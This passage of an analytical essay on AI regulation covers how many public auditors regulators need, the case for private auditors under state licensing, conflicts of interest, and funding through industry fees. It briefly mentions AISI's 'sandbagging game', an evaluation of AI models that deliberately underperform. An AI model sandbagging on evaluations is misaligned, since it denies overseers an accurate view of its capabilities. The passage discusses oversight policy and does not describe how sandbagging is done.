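By this reasoning, public bodies would run the grey-box and white-box tests for the most serious AI risks. Private auditors would check companies' management and security and run standard black-box tests. The state would license these auditors and punish poor work. Stein and colleagues scaled the staff of comparable American regulators to the size of the US generative AI industry, which they took to be $25 billion in 2024. They concluded that a jurisdiction such as the US or the EU may need hundreds of public auditors, and they expect that investigating a single threat could occupy up to a dozen people. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, so it could manage three such investigations at once if it did nothing else.

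They call these figures rough and accept that an industry's size doesn't determine how much auditing it needs. They did not measure whether the nine regimes worked. Aviation is a less reassuring model than its ranking suggests, because the US regulator had left much of the Boeing 737 Max's safety certification to Boeing employees before two crashes killed 346 people.

Their division of labour also works poorly for training data. They include data audits among the checks on management that private firms could do. But a training corpus can contain medical records, trade secrets and illegal images, so by their own test of sensitivity, the government should be closely involved in inspecting it. A private firm could more safely check that the developer keeps a complete list of its sources.

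The experience of the nine industries gives agencies a good reason to do some of this work themselves early on. In aviation, medical products and several other fields, public bodies learned what a sound audit looked like from years of direct access. They could then write standards and hand more of the work to private auditors. A regulator that starts by outsourcing would have to rely on the auditors to tell it what good work is.

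In Europe, Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 in the AI Office's compliance and safety units. Both figures come from people who want a stronger AI Office, and neither shows how many of the staff should be engineers. According to Stein and colleagues, technical specialists make up more than 70% of the US Food and Drug Administration's auditing teams. The share at AISI was about 36% in 2025, though the two organisations may not count the same jobs as technical.

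### Private auditors under public supervision

The hiring record supports Brundage and colleagues' case for private auditors, who can offer higher pay, hire foreigners and decide within days. A draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have CAISSI license independent auditing organisations. The largest developers would have to use one, but would not have to follow its recommendations. CAISSI's troubles strengthen the case for private auditors, because a president can dismiss the head of one government centre much more easily than silence several independent auditors.

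The main objection is still that companies would be choosing and paying their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers had auditors chosen at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory was within the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show which one mattered most.

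An AI regulator could copy this design, but choosing auditors at random works only if there are enough of them. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to assess the most advanced models as very thin, and its members often work with the companies. FAR.AI, for example, took part in AISI's sandbagging game alongside Anthropic, whose models it may now assess for the AI Office. This link is not evidence of bias, but a rule excluding every organisation with one might leave nobody to do the work. Some of the measurements are also harder to repeat than in Gujarat, where an inspector only had to return to the same chimney. To check a private auditor's probe or corpus search, the agency needs its own access and at least a small team able to do the same work.

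Public bodies have conflicts of interest too. Ian Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI, which turned out to cost him a great deal of money. Staff who hope to work for a developer later have a similar conflict, which selling shares does not remove. IFP supports a foundation through which companies and charities could fund projects at NIST, including CAISI's, but this would add to the problem because CAISI could come to depend on the firms whose models it tests.

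A compulsory fee would raise money from the industry without giving individual companies influence over the agencies. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms already pay the European Commission an annual fee for their own supervision. The AI Act appears to contain no equivalent fee for model developers, so the AI Office's posts for 2027 depend on the EU's general budget.
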